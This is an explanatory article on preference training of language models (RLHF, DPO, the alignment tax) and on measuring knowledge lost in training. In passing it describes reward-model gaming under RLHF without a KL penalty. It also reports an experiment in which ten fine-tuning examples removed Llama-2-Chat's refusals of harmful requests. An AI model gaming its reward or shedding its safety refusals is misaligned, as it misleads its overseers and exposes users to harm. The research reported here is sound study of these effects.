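# Knowledge Retention and Training Efficiency in Preference-Based Alignment of Language Models

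## How preference training works and why it can cost knowledge

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better and one as worse, and adjust the model so that it favours the better kind. Much of what people like about chatbots, such as their tone and helpfulness, comes from this stage. But the training changes the same weights (the billions of numbers inside the model) that carry what the model learned earlier, so the model may get questions wrong that it used to get right. Knowledge retention is the share of questions the model could answer before preference training that it can still answer afterwards. Several methods raise it, but they need very different amounts of computing time, memory and data, so developers have to weigh retention against these demands.

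### From pretraining to preferences

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Pretraining sets the model's weights by training it to predict the next token over an enormous body of text, and the model acquires most of its factual knowledge at this stage.

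A model that has only been pretrained, known as a base model, is a poor assistant even when it can produce the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model, continuing from the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly names George W. Bush but doesn't stop there, and continues with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a convention on plant varieties.

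Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with much of this. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains to reproduce them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this step to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). But demonstrations take expert effort, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Preference training therefore uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

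Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability. After SFT, developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains the model on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The older way to use preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with a second network, the reward model $r(x,y)$, which gives each answer a single score. To fit the scores to people's choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

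$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that a labeler is equally likely to prefer either one. When one answer scores 1 point higher, the predicted chance that the labeler prefers it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' recorded choices as likely as possible. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yielded up to 36 pairs. The labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the training signal was noisy.

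Next, the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the weights towards answers with high scores. Left alone, this process would find answers that please the reward model and nobody else. The objective therefore includes a penalty:

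$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \Big]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training, usually the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly divergence from the reference model is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings were best with $\beta$ around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 2$.

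None of those reasons is about knowledge. The formula averages over $\mathcal{D}$, the prompts in the preference training set, so the penalty directly restrains the model only on prompts like those. If the set contains few prompts about chemistry or French grammar, the effect on the model's answers in those subjects depends on how the weight changes happen to carry over.

### Direct preference optimization

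RLHF requires a separate reward model, answers sampled throughout training, and an algorithm that can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the same optimum can be reached more simply, by training with a single classification-style loss on stored pairs. They named this method direct preference optimization (DPO). The derivation starts from the RLHF objective above and solves for the best policy. Lambert works through it line by line in *Lecture 6* of the course that goes with his book.

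Since the KL term is itself an average over the policy's answers, the whole objective is the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimizing the average of

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) \;-\; \log\Big(e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big)$$

Inside the second logarithm stands the reference model's probability for each answer, scaled by a factor that grows with the reward. These scaled numbers do not add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, the normalizer $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, gives a proper distribution:

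$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

For each prompt, the quantity to minimize is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The normalizer $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 20% and B 80%, and the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. The optimal policy gives A a probability of about 40% when $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.9% when $\beta = 0.1$. The optimal policy always reweights the reference model's probabilities, but the reweighting can be drastic when $\beta$ is small.

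For a real prompt nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because the sum runs over every possible answer. The trick in DPO is to solve the formula for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it. The chance that a person prefers $y_w$ now depends on nothing except the probabilities that the two models give to two answers, and a computer can work those out easily. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and making the recorded choices as likely as possible gives the DPO loss:

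$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\Delta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is an answer's log-ratio, which is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if it has made it less probable. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the reward margin, which is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's, all multiplied by $\beta$.

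In an example with one pair and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model and the reference model start out identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the margin is 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Some steps later, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it about 7.4 times as probable as it was. The rejected answer has a log-ratio of −8, which makes it about a three-thousandth as probable as it was. The margin is now $0.1 \times (2 - (-8)) = 1.0$ and the loss is $-\log \sigma(1.0) = 0.313$. The pair's weight in the gradient has also fallen from 0.5 to 0.27, because DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the model orders it. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

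If the chosen answer instead has a log-ratio of −3 and the rejected one −13, the margin is still 1.0 and the loss still 0.313, but the chosen answer is now about one-twentieth as probable as before training. Lambert warns that because the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall while both answers become less likely. Probabilities over all answers sum to one, so any probability these two lose goes to text that no labeler compared.

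By the same arithmetic, $\beta$ determines how far apart the two log-ratios must move to reach a given margin. A margin of 1.0 requires a gap of 10 when $\beta = 0.1$ but only 2 when $\beta = 0.5$, so with the larger $\beta$ the gradient shrinks before the model has moved far. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to the reference, as in RLHF.

PPO and DPO restrain the policy differently, though. PPO applies its penalty to newly generated answers throughout training, so the penalty responds to how the policy has actually changed. In DPO, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the KL constraint is only implicit in the use of the reference model. The DPO loss compares two stored answers per prompt and never measures the divergence itself. The result is guaranteed to equal the RLHF optimum only when the equations are solved exactly, and a finite set of pairs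 can only approximate that solution. Researchers have since proposed many other preference losses, partly to fix such weaknesses.

### The alignment tax

The harm that alignment does to a model's other abilities is usually called the *alignment tax*, a term that predates DPO and once had a wider meaning. Wiktionary traces its first recorded use to an August 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano used it for the gap between an AI that is robustly trying to do what its user wants and one that is merely competent, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, markovial and Dakara count extra developer time and compute as part of the tax, alongside lost performance. Work on language models has mostly used the term for lost performance alone.

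Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, were among the first to measure such a tax on language models. They used a mild intervention, putting a long prompt of polite, helpful example conversations before the task without changing any weights. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did markedly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word, there was a small loss at every size. The results were encouraging for large models, but the researchers pointed out that stronger interventions might well reduce performance.

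InstructGPT's training was a stronger intervention, and it did reduce the model's knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues compared the original GPT-3 with versions trained with SFT or PPO, using public benchmarks unrelated to the preference data. The scores here are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few solved examples in each prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions on a passage, F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 |
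| DROP (reasoning over a passage, F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation, accuracy) | 0.791 | 0.741 | 0.759 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from a text, accuracy) | 0.614 | 0.700 | 0.711 |

Most of the drop in scores on the two reading tests appears in the PPO column, though the comparison between stages is rough because PPO started from a slightly different SFT model than the one in the table. RTE scores improved. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the share of truthful and informative answers rose from 25% to 75% under one of the prompts. Labelers also preferred the finished InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

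It is hard to say how much of this was lost knowledge. SQuADv2 and DROP supply the passage that contains the answer, so they test reading more than memory. Their F1 score measures how many words an answer shares with a short target, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose points for a correct answer. The drop in translation looks more like a real loss of skill, but the scores don't show whether the ability was gone from the weights or the model had only stopped using it in that setting.

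The KL penalty did not prevent the losses. On a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised the coefficient to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, and used the pretrained GPT itself as the reference model. The scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. One would expect this if closeness to the old model on customers' prompts is weak evidence of closeness elsewhere. Mixing pretraining data into the PPO stage worked much better, though it doubled the training time.

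Those results are from 2022, on a model that is now very old. The effect still occurs, but its size varies widely. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports scores at two alignment strengths for two open base models. At the stronger setting, Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.22 to 65.50, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 71.39 to 69.31. Llama 3.1 8B lost about two points on GSM8K and gained slightly on MMLU. The paper describes the decline in reasoning as slight, which is fair for Llama but hardly for Qwen, which lost nearly 17 points. Averaging the benchmark scores would have hidden most of these differences.

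The term has widened again. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) applies it to lower scores on reasoning benchmarks, less varied answers, and worse calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matches its accuracy less well.

### Knowledge kept and resources spent

Preserving a model's earlier knowledge during preference training takes more computing time, memory, or written and labelled data, because a preference pair carries no information about the rest of what the model knows. The developer has to get that information elsewhere, perhaps by training on old data alongside the new or by sampling fresh answers from the model, and both take work that plain DPO avoids. InstructGPT's doubled training time is an example. Training the largest model still took only 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, but the extra computation produced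 no clear gain in human preference.

Training efficiency and knowledge retention do not always conflict. Stopping preference training earlier saves computing time and can also help the model retain knowledge, because its weights stay closer to where they began. But the model then learns less of what people prefer. Skipping preference training altogether would preserve all the old knowledge and use no computing time, so comparing methods means little unless they achieve similar gains in preference.

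A useful tool for such comparisons is the Pareto frontier. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every quantity and strictly better on at least one. The frontier consists of the methods that no other method dominates. Here is an invented example with four methods that please human judges equally well:

| Method | GPU-hours | Knowledge retained |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90% |
| B | 20 | 96% |
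| C | 25 | 94% |
| D | 40 | 97% |

B takes less time than C and retains more knowledge, so nobody has a reason to choose C. A, B and D form the frontier, and the choice among them depends on the developer's needs. Going from A to B adds six points and takes ten more hours, while going from B to D adds one point and takes twenty more. For a medical model, that last point might be worth the extra time.

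The frontier also depends on which measures the table includes. Suppose judges preferred C's answers to the original model's 70% of the time, but preferred the other three methods' answers only 60% of the time. With preference as a third column, no method would dominate C, and C would join the frontier.

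## How to measure what a model has forgotten

To place a method on a frontier like this, a developer needs a number for the knowledge retained. The obvious way to get one is to test the model before and after preference training and compare the scores. But a lower score can mean several different things. Suppose a model used to get a four-option question about the capital of Australia right, and now the scoring program marks it wrong. Any of these could be the reason:

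- The fact is gone from the weights, and the model would have to learn it again.
- The fact is still in the weights but is harder to elicit, so the usual prompt no longer brings it out.
- The answer format has changed. The model replies "Canberra", and the scoring program accepts only the letter B.
- The model never knew the answer. It made a lucky guess the first time, and the luck did not recur.

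These need different responses. Training on old data might restore a missing fact, but it won't help if the fault is in the scoring program, and a lucky guess needs no fix.

### Why averages hide losses

Most work on the alignment tax measures forgetting as a drop in average benchmark score. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, averages a model's scores on a set of general benchmarks, calls the result $C(\pi)$, and defines forgetting as $C(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - C(\pi_\theta)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\pi_\theta$ is the trained one.

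That difference is a net change. If a model loses 100 correct answers during training and gains 100 new ones, the measured forgetting is zero. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) object in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that facts are not interchangeable, since recalling one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore track each question separately and measure two kinds of change. Forgetting, $F$, is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it. Backward transfer, $BT$, is the share that went from wrong to correct. The change in ordinary accuracy is $BT - F$, so accuracy alone cannot show the size of either.

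Average accuracy can hide losses that matter to users. After a correction for guessing, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.5% on the test questions and the instruction-tuned version scored 55.1%. But 10.8% of the questions went from correct to wrong, and 11.4% went from wrong to correct.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

Counting question by question makes guessing a bigger problem. If two programs answer two-option questions by tossing a coin, the first will be right and the second wrong on about a quarter of the questions. A naive count would record this as 25% forgetting, although there was no knowledge to lose.

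Harmon and colleagues subtract the changes that chance would produce. They assume that on each question the model either knows the answer or picks at random among the $k$ options. Wrong guesses are then $k-1$ times as common as lucky ones. If accuracy is $a$, all of the $1-a$ wrong answers are failed guesses, and the share of questions that the model got right by luck is

$$x = \frac{1-a}{k-1}$$

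For chance alone to turn a correct answer into a wrong one, the model must guess luckily before training and answer wrongly afterwards. If the two events are independent, their probabilities multiply:

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-a_{\text{post}}\big), \qquad F_{\text{true}} = \max\big(F - F_{\text{chance}},\, 0\big)$$

The part of backward transfer due to chance is the same product, so the correction lowers both counts by the same amount. The net change in accuracy stays the same unless one of the counts reaches zero.

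As an example, take a test of 100 four-option questions on which a model's score falls from 80 to 70, with no newly correct answers. Ten questions have gone from correct to wrong, so $F$ is 10 points. Before training the model got 20 questions wrong, which implies about $20/3 = 6.7$ lucky guesses among its 80 correct answers. After training it gets 30% of the questions wrong. So

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{0.20}{3} \times 0.30 = 0.02, \qquad F_{\text{true}} = 0.10 - 0.02 = 0.08$$

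Chance explains 2 points of the fall from 80% to 70%, and the other 8 points are forgetting. Harmon and colleagues use the same example and give the adjusted figure as about 6%, but their formula gives 8%. Before training, the model knew about 73.3 of the 100 answers, excluding lucky guesses. It lost 8 of those, or 11%, so its knowledge retention is 89%.

The estimate of 8 points depends on the assumption of independence. The formula uses the model's overall error rate after training, 30%, as the chance that it now misses a question it had guessed correctly. But if the model had to guess on a question before training, it probably has to guess again afterwards, and a random guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time. Chance would then explain $6.7 \times 0.75 = 5$ of the ten lost answers, leaving 5 points of real forgetting. Language models don't guess at random, though. A model that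 favours an option for a bad reason may well favour it again after training, and if it repeated all its old guesses, chance would explain none of the loss. There is some sign of this in the example, because fresh random guesses on the 20 questions the model had missed should have produced about five newly correct answers, and there were none. The same test is therefore compatible with anything from 5 to 10 points of forgetting, depending on how the model guesses.

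The correction is still much better than nothing, and it is easy to compute because it needs only two accuracies and the number of options. A developer who needs more precision could ask each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, to make lucky guesses easier to spot.

### Forgetting by training stage and subject

Harmon and colleagues applied these counts to almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks. The models reasoned step by step before choosing an option. Prompts for base models also included a few solved examples to teach the format. The table gives chance-adjusted totals as percentages of all questions, with ranges where a row covers several models.

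| Training stage | Models | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 3B to 32B | 6.7–8.5 | 8.2–11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training from a base model | QwQ and the DeepSeek-R1 distillations | 5.4–9.3 | 10.0–15.4 |
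| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 and LIMO | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, much data | Seven models | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

Most of these losses are moderate, and Harmon and colleagues conclude that common training pipelines cause far less forgetting than earlier research on sequential training suggests. When a model is pretrained further on a narrow domain, it loses more general-knowledge answers than it gains. Instruction tuning and reasoning training usually bring more gains than losses. Many of the gains probably come from knowledge the base model already had. A base model often needs a carefully built prompt to produce that knowledge, and instruction tuning removes that need.

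The instruction-tuning rows are the closest to preference training, but they compare a base model with a finished chat model, so they can't separate the effects of SFT from those of any later preference training.

The results also differ by subject. After instruction tuning of the four Qwen2.5 models, 16 to 19% of the mathematics questions went from wrong to correct, and only 4 to 8% went from correct to wrong. In the "culture" group, 12 to 17% went from correct to wrong, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1. Larger models tended to forget less overall, but not in the "knowledge" group, where forgetting was 6.8% at 3 billion parameters, 15.0% at 7 billion, 23.4% at 14 billion and 15.3% at 32 billion.

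The group labels can mislead. The culture group has only two tasks, one on sports and one on recommending films, and the knowledge group includes counting objects and a reading test as well as general trivia. Harmon and colleagues grouped benchmarks partly by how similar their forgetting trends were, which tends to make the groups differ more sharply than if the researchers had chosen the groups before measuring forgetting. The finding that losses are uneven looks solid, but two tasks are too few to show that "culture" is especially fragile.

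The results also include some random variation, because the models sampled their answers and would not produce exactly the same ones on a second run. INTELLECT-2, one of the models in the study, seems to have changed very little in training but still showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. That suggests a noise level of about one point for a strong model with 32 billion parameters, and it could be higher for weaker models.

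### Lost or only hidden

None of these counts can distinguish a missing fact from one that the prompt fails to bring out, as Harmon and colleagues state explicitly. Roitman's textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) separates the two by cause. In this account, catastrophic forgetting happens mainly during SFT and further pretraining, when new weight updates overwrite old knowledge. Roitman describes the alignment tax as an effect of preference optimization that suppresses knowledge but leaves it in the weights.

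Roitman also proposes checks to distinguish the alignment tax from forgetting. If a careful prompt or a few solved examples bring the ability back, the problem is the alignment tax. If even many examples fail, or if the model has become much worse at predicting ordinary pretraining text, the problem is forgetting. The checks are sensible, but the evidence doesn't support tying the destruction of abilities to one stage of training and their suppression to another.

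Several studies have found that fine-tuning hides a great deal of knowledge without destroying it. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) made an early case for this. Harmon and colleagues summarize its result as showing that fine-tuning skews the model's implicit inference about which task a prompt poses but does not erase the underlying abilities. A model that has just trained on one kind of task may treat a prompt for an old task as if it belonged to the new kind. If so, a prompt that makes the old task clearer should help. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites the work of Kotha and colleagues as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.

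Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tried to restore performance that a model had lost. They started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused every harmful request in a standard test, for a safety score of 100%. They then trained it for ten passes over ten examples that gave it a new, wholly obedient identity, and the score fell to 0%. Ten passes over ten examples of refusals raised the score back to about 99%. Safety training typically uses more than 100,000 examples, so it is unlikely that ten examples erased what the model had learned and another ten retaught it.

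Their more careful experiment used invented people, so they knew exactly which facts the model had seen. They trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To find out whether the facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues briefly trained the damaged model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The halves did not overlap, so this training could restore the model's ability to answer such questions but could not supply the missing facts. Accuracy on the untrained half returned to nearly 100% for the model at 150 steps and to 96% for the model at the end of training. This test therefore left only about 4 points of the lost accuracy unrecovered, whereas an ordinary before-and-after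 comparison would have shown a loss of 80 or 90 points.

Palit and colleagues showed why this can happen by training a small transformer (the standard architecture for language models) on two sets of invented biographies, A and B. They then trained it on new people whose hometowns, employers and other details came from the same pool of answers as those in B. Recall of A collapsed early, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined. No fact from A reappeared in training, so the recovery had to come from knowledge that had survived the collapse.

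Their explanation uses a simplified model of memory in which the network looks up each fact $i$ by a key, a vector with two parts:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\; e_i$$

The vector $\mu$ is common to all the facts, because questions about people's hometowns, say, all look much alike. The vector $e_i$ belongs to one fact only, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. At the start of the new training, all the new facts push the network towards the same pool of answers. Since the old keys also contain $\mu$, this push moves the internal representation $h_a$ of every old fact $a$ in the same direction, at a rate of approximately

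$$\dot h_a = -\alpha\, \bar{\delta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error gradient of the new facts. The old facts now give answers from the wrong pool, but their positions relative to one another have barely changed, so the information that tells them apart is still there.

Later the common shift interferes with the new facts too. The network's normalization layer keeps the overall size of each representation fixed, so a large common part shrinks the part that distinguishes one new person from another. Training therefore reverses the shift, and many of the old facts become readable again. Meanwhile, smaller changes that differ from fact to fact accumulate and do lasting damage. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the transformer's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

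They found much the same in a real pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B. They tracked facts that the model already answered correctly while training it on new ones. When the new facts were about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. When they were about real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered, even after the model had learned all the new facts. In both cases, removing only the dominant direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

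So fine-tuning on new facts mostly hid old knowledge in these experiments and slowly eroded some of it, although under Roitman's scheme it should have destroyed it. Tests of recovery can show that knowledge survived, but when no prompt brings an answer back, the knowledge may be gone or the researcher may not have found the right method. In the product experiment, the old facts did not appear in tests of recall, and only an edit to the weights revealed that they had survived.

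None of these recovery experiments tested what DPO or PPO does to stored facts, so the other half of the claim, that preference training only suppresses them, remains open. Both methods change the weights by gradient descent, as SFT does, and nothing in their objectives prevents the same gradual loss of individual facts. It seems best not to rely on the training stage to distinguish suppression from loss, and to run a recovery test whenever the difference matters.

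### When a change of format looks like forgetting

Some of the worst results in the study by Harmon and colleagues reflect problems with the models' output rather than forgotten knowledge. Two models that Nvidia had trained heavily on code lost 15% and 18% of the questions. They often put their answers inside Python code or, when the options were numbers, replied with a number instead of the letter the instructions asked for. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which lost 21%, sometimes produced random text in several languages. Models further pretrained on code seemed to forget a lot when given an ordinary chat prompt, but much less when the prompt included a few solved examples.

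A study of knowledge has to separate forgetting an answer from failing to give it as the required letter, because the two faults have different remedies. A developer whose software needs the letter may not care whether the model still knows the answer.

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, found a clear case in preference training. Yuan took Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, fine-tuned it on tasks about company filings, and then trained it on preference pairs with a variant of DPO. The variant divides each answer's log-probability by its length in tokens, and it includes a retention term, an extra part of the loss that keeps up the probability of the chosen answer. Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds and tested each resulting model on three tasks of 160 questions:

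- Extraction: read a passage and return the company's stock ticker, the section of the filing and the date.
- JSON calls: turn a request into a structured command with the right tool and the right ticker.
- Routing: assign a request to one of five categories by replying with the category's label and nothing else.

Under strict scoring, which required the exact expected text, average extraction accuracy fell from 0.975 before preference training to 0.616 partway through it. When Yuan counted equivalent forms as correct, the same answers scored 0.988. The models had started to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". In the first seed, 69 of the 72 answers that strict scoring rejected were correct in substance.

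A researcher who writes rules of this kind after seeing the results can excuse almost anything. The risk is small here because Yuan noticed the problem in a pilot run and set the rule before the main run, and the rule covers only the name of the section.

### Showing that an ability survived

Once the scoring is right, researchers still have to decide how small a loss must be for an ability to count as preserved. Papers often report "no significant difference" between the scores before and after training. This is weak evidence of preservation, since a study with few questions or few training runs will often miss a real loss.

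An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The researcher first chooses the smallest change that would matter, and may claim preservation only if the data rule out a change that large or larger. Yuan chose 5 points, or 8 questions out of 160. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one against a loss and one against a gain of 5 points or more. Passing both is the same as having a 90% confidence interval entirely between −5 and +5 points.

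Yuan demanded this of two intervals. One reflects the variation between training runs, and the other the variation between questions. At least seven of the eight seeds also had to stay within 5 points individually. Yuan fixed these rules after looking at two of the seeds and before running the other six. Yuan reports the following results:

| Task | Before | After | Change | 90% interval over seeds | 90% interval over questions | Verdict |
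|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Equivalent |
| JSON calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Equivalence not shown |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | Not equivalent |

The JSON result shows why the test is useful. The average loss is under 5 points, and so is every value in the interval over seeds. But the interval over questions reaches −5.31, so the data can't quite exclude a loss of 5 points, which Yuan had decided in advance would matter. Both intervals exclude zero, so the model did get worse. Over the eight runs there were 45 lost answers and no gains, and 28 of the 45 fell on five questions. Most of the losses were wrong tickers.

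The limit of 5 points is a judgement, as Yuan acknowledges. A developer who can't accept a 4-point loss would want a tighter limit, and testing against it takes more questions or more training runs.

Routing got much worse, and format changes explain only part of the decline. Yuan separated invalid labels from valid but wrong ones. Invalid labels peaked at 19.6% of replies in the middle of training, when the models were producing nonexistent labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", and fell to 10.6% by the end. Valid but wrong labels rose throughout, from 14.8% at the first checkpoint to 25.8% at the last. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would have seen it recover slightly, from 58.7% to 63.6%, while the models were still getting worse at choosing the right category.

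The reward margin rose steadily to about 7 in every run, whether performance on the task in question held up or collapsed, so it did not indicate forgetting. At least 96% of the margin came from lowering the probability of the rejected answers, and the chosen answers ended up about as probable as they had been at the start. By the end, each token of a rejected answer was on average more than a million times less probable than under the reference model. The same models had a margin of only about 3 when measured without the 4-bit compression that Yuan used in training, so the size of the margin also depends on the set-up.

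These figures are weak evidence about DPO in general. Yuan studied one small model and trained only 0.034% of its weights. The preference pairs were synthetic, and the two answers in each pair were easy to tell apart. In most pairs, another language model had made the rejected answer by shortening a good one and removing its numbers and dates. The three tasks also barely test whether the model retained stored facts. In extraction, the passage supplies the answers, and the model had learned the routing labels only shortly before, from 130 examples in its fine-tuning data. The model may have kept its extraction performance partly because at least half of the extraction questions involved the same companies and sections as the preference pairs.

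The experiment also had no run without the retention term, so it is unclear what damaged routing. Training the model to make the rejected answers less likely may have done it. The retention term could also have done it, because it trains the model to reproduce the chosen answers, which in most pairs were around 200 words of analysis, while the right reply in routing is a single label.

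## How preference losses pull a model away from its starting point

Yuan's experiment leaves the push against rejected answers and the pull towards chosen ones as the two possible causes of the collapse in routing. Both come from the loss function, and its gradient shows how strong each is at any point in training.

### The DPO gradient

Let $g = \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$ stand for the gap between the two log-ratios of a preference pair. The reward margin is $\beta g$, and the DPO loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta g)$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $g$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)$. The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the derivative of $g$ with respect to the weights $\theta$. The chain rule then gives

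$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)\;\nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

A training step moves the weights against the gradient, which pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)$ sets the strength of both pushes.

The reference model affects only the factor $\sigma(-\beta g)$, so it changes the size of a pair's gradient but not its direction. This factor falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.007 when the margin $\beta g$ reaches 5. It never reaches zero or changes sign, so DPO doesn't pull a model back towards its starting point unless the data contain contradictory labels. In RLHF, the KL penalty does pull the policy back once further divergence would add more to the penalty than to the reward. *LSC-DPO* (2026) notes that the behaviour of the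 optimization depends on the product $\beta g$. At a gap of $g = 50$, for example, the factor is 0.007 when $\beta = 0.1$ but 0.38 when $\beta = 0.01$.

The loss also depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. With $\beta = 0.1$, log-ratios of −2 and −12, or −30 and −40, give the same margin of 1.0 as the +2 and −8 in the earlier example. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. They point out that both answers are initially far more probable than meaningless text, so general forgetting during training tends to lower both. Once the gap is wide enough, the loss does almost nothing to raise them again.

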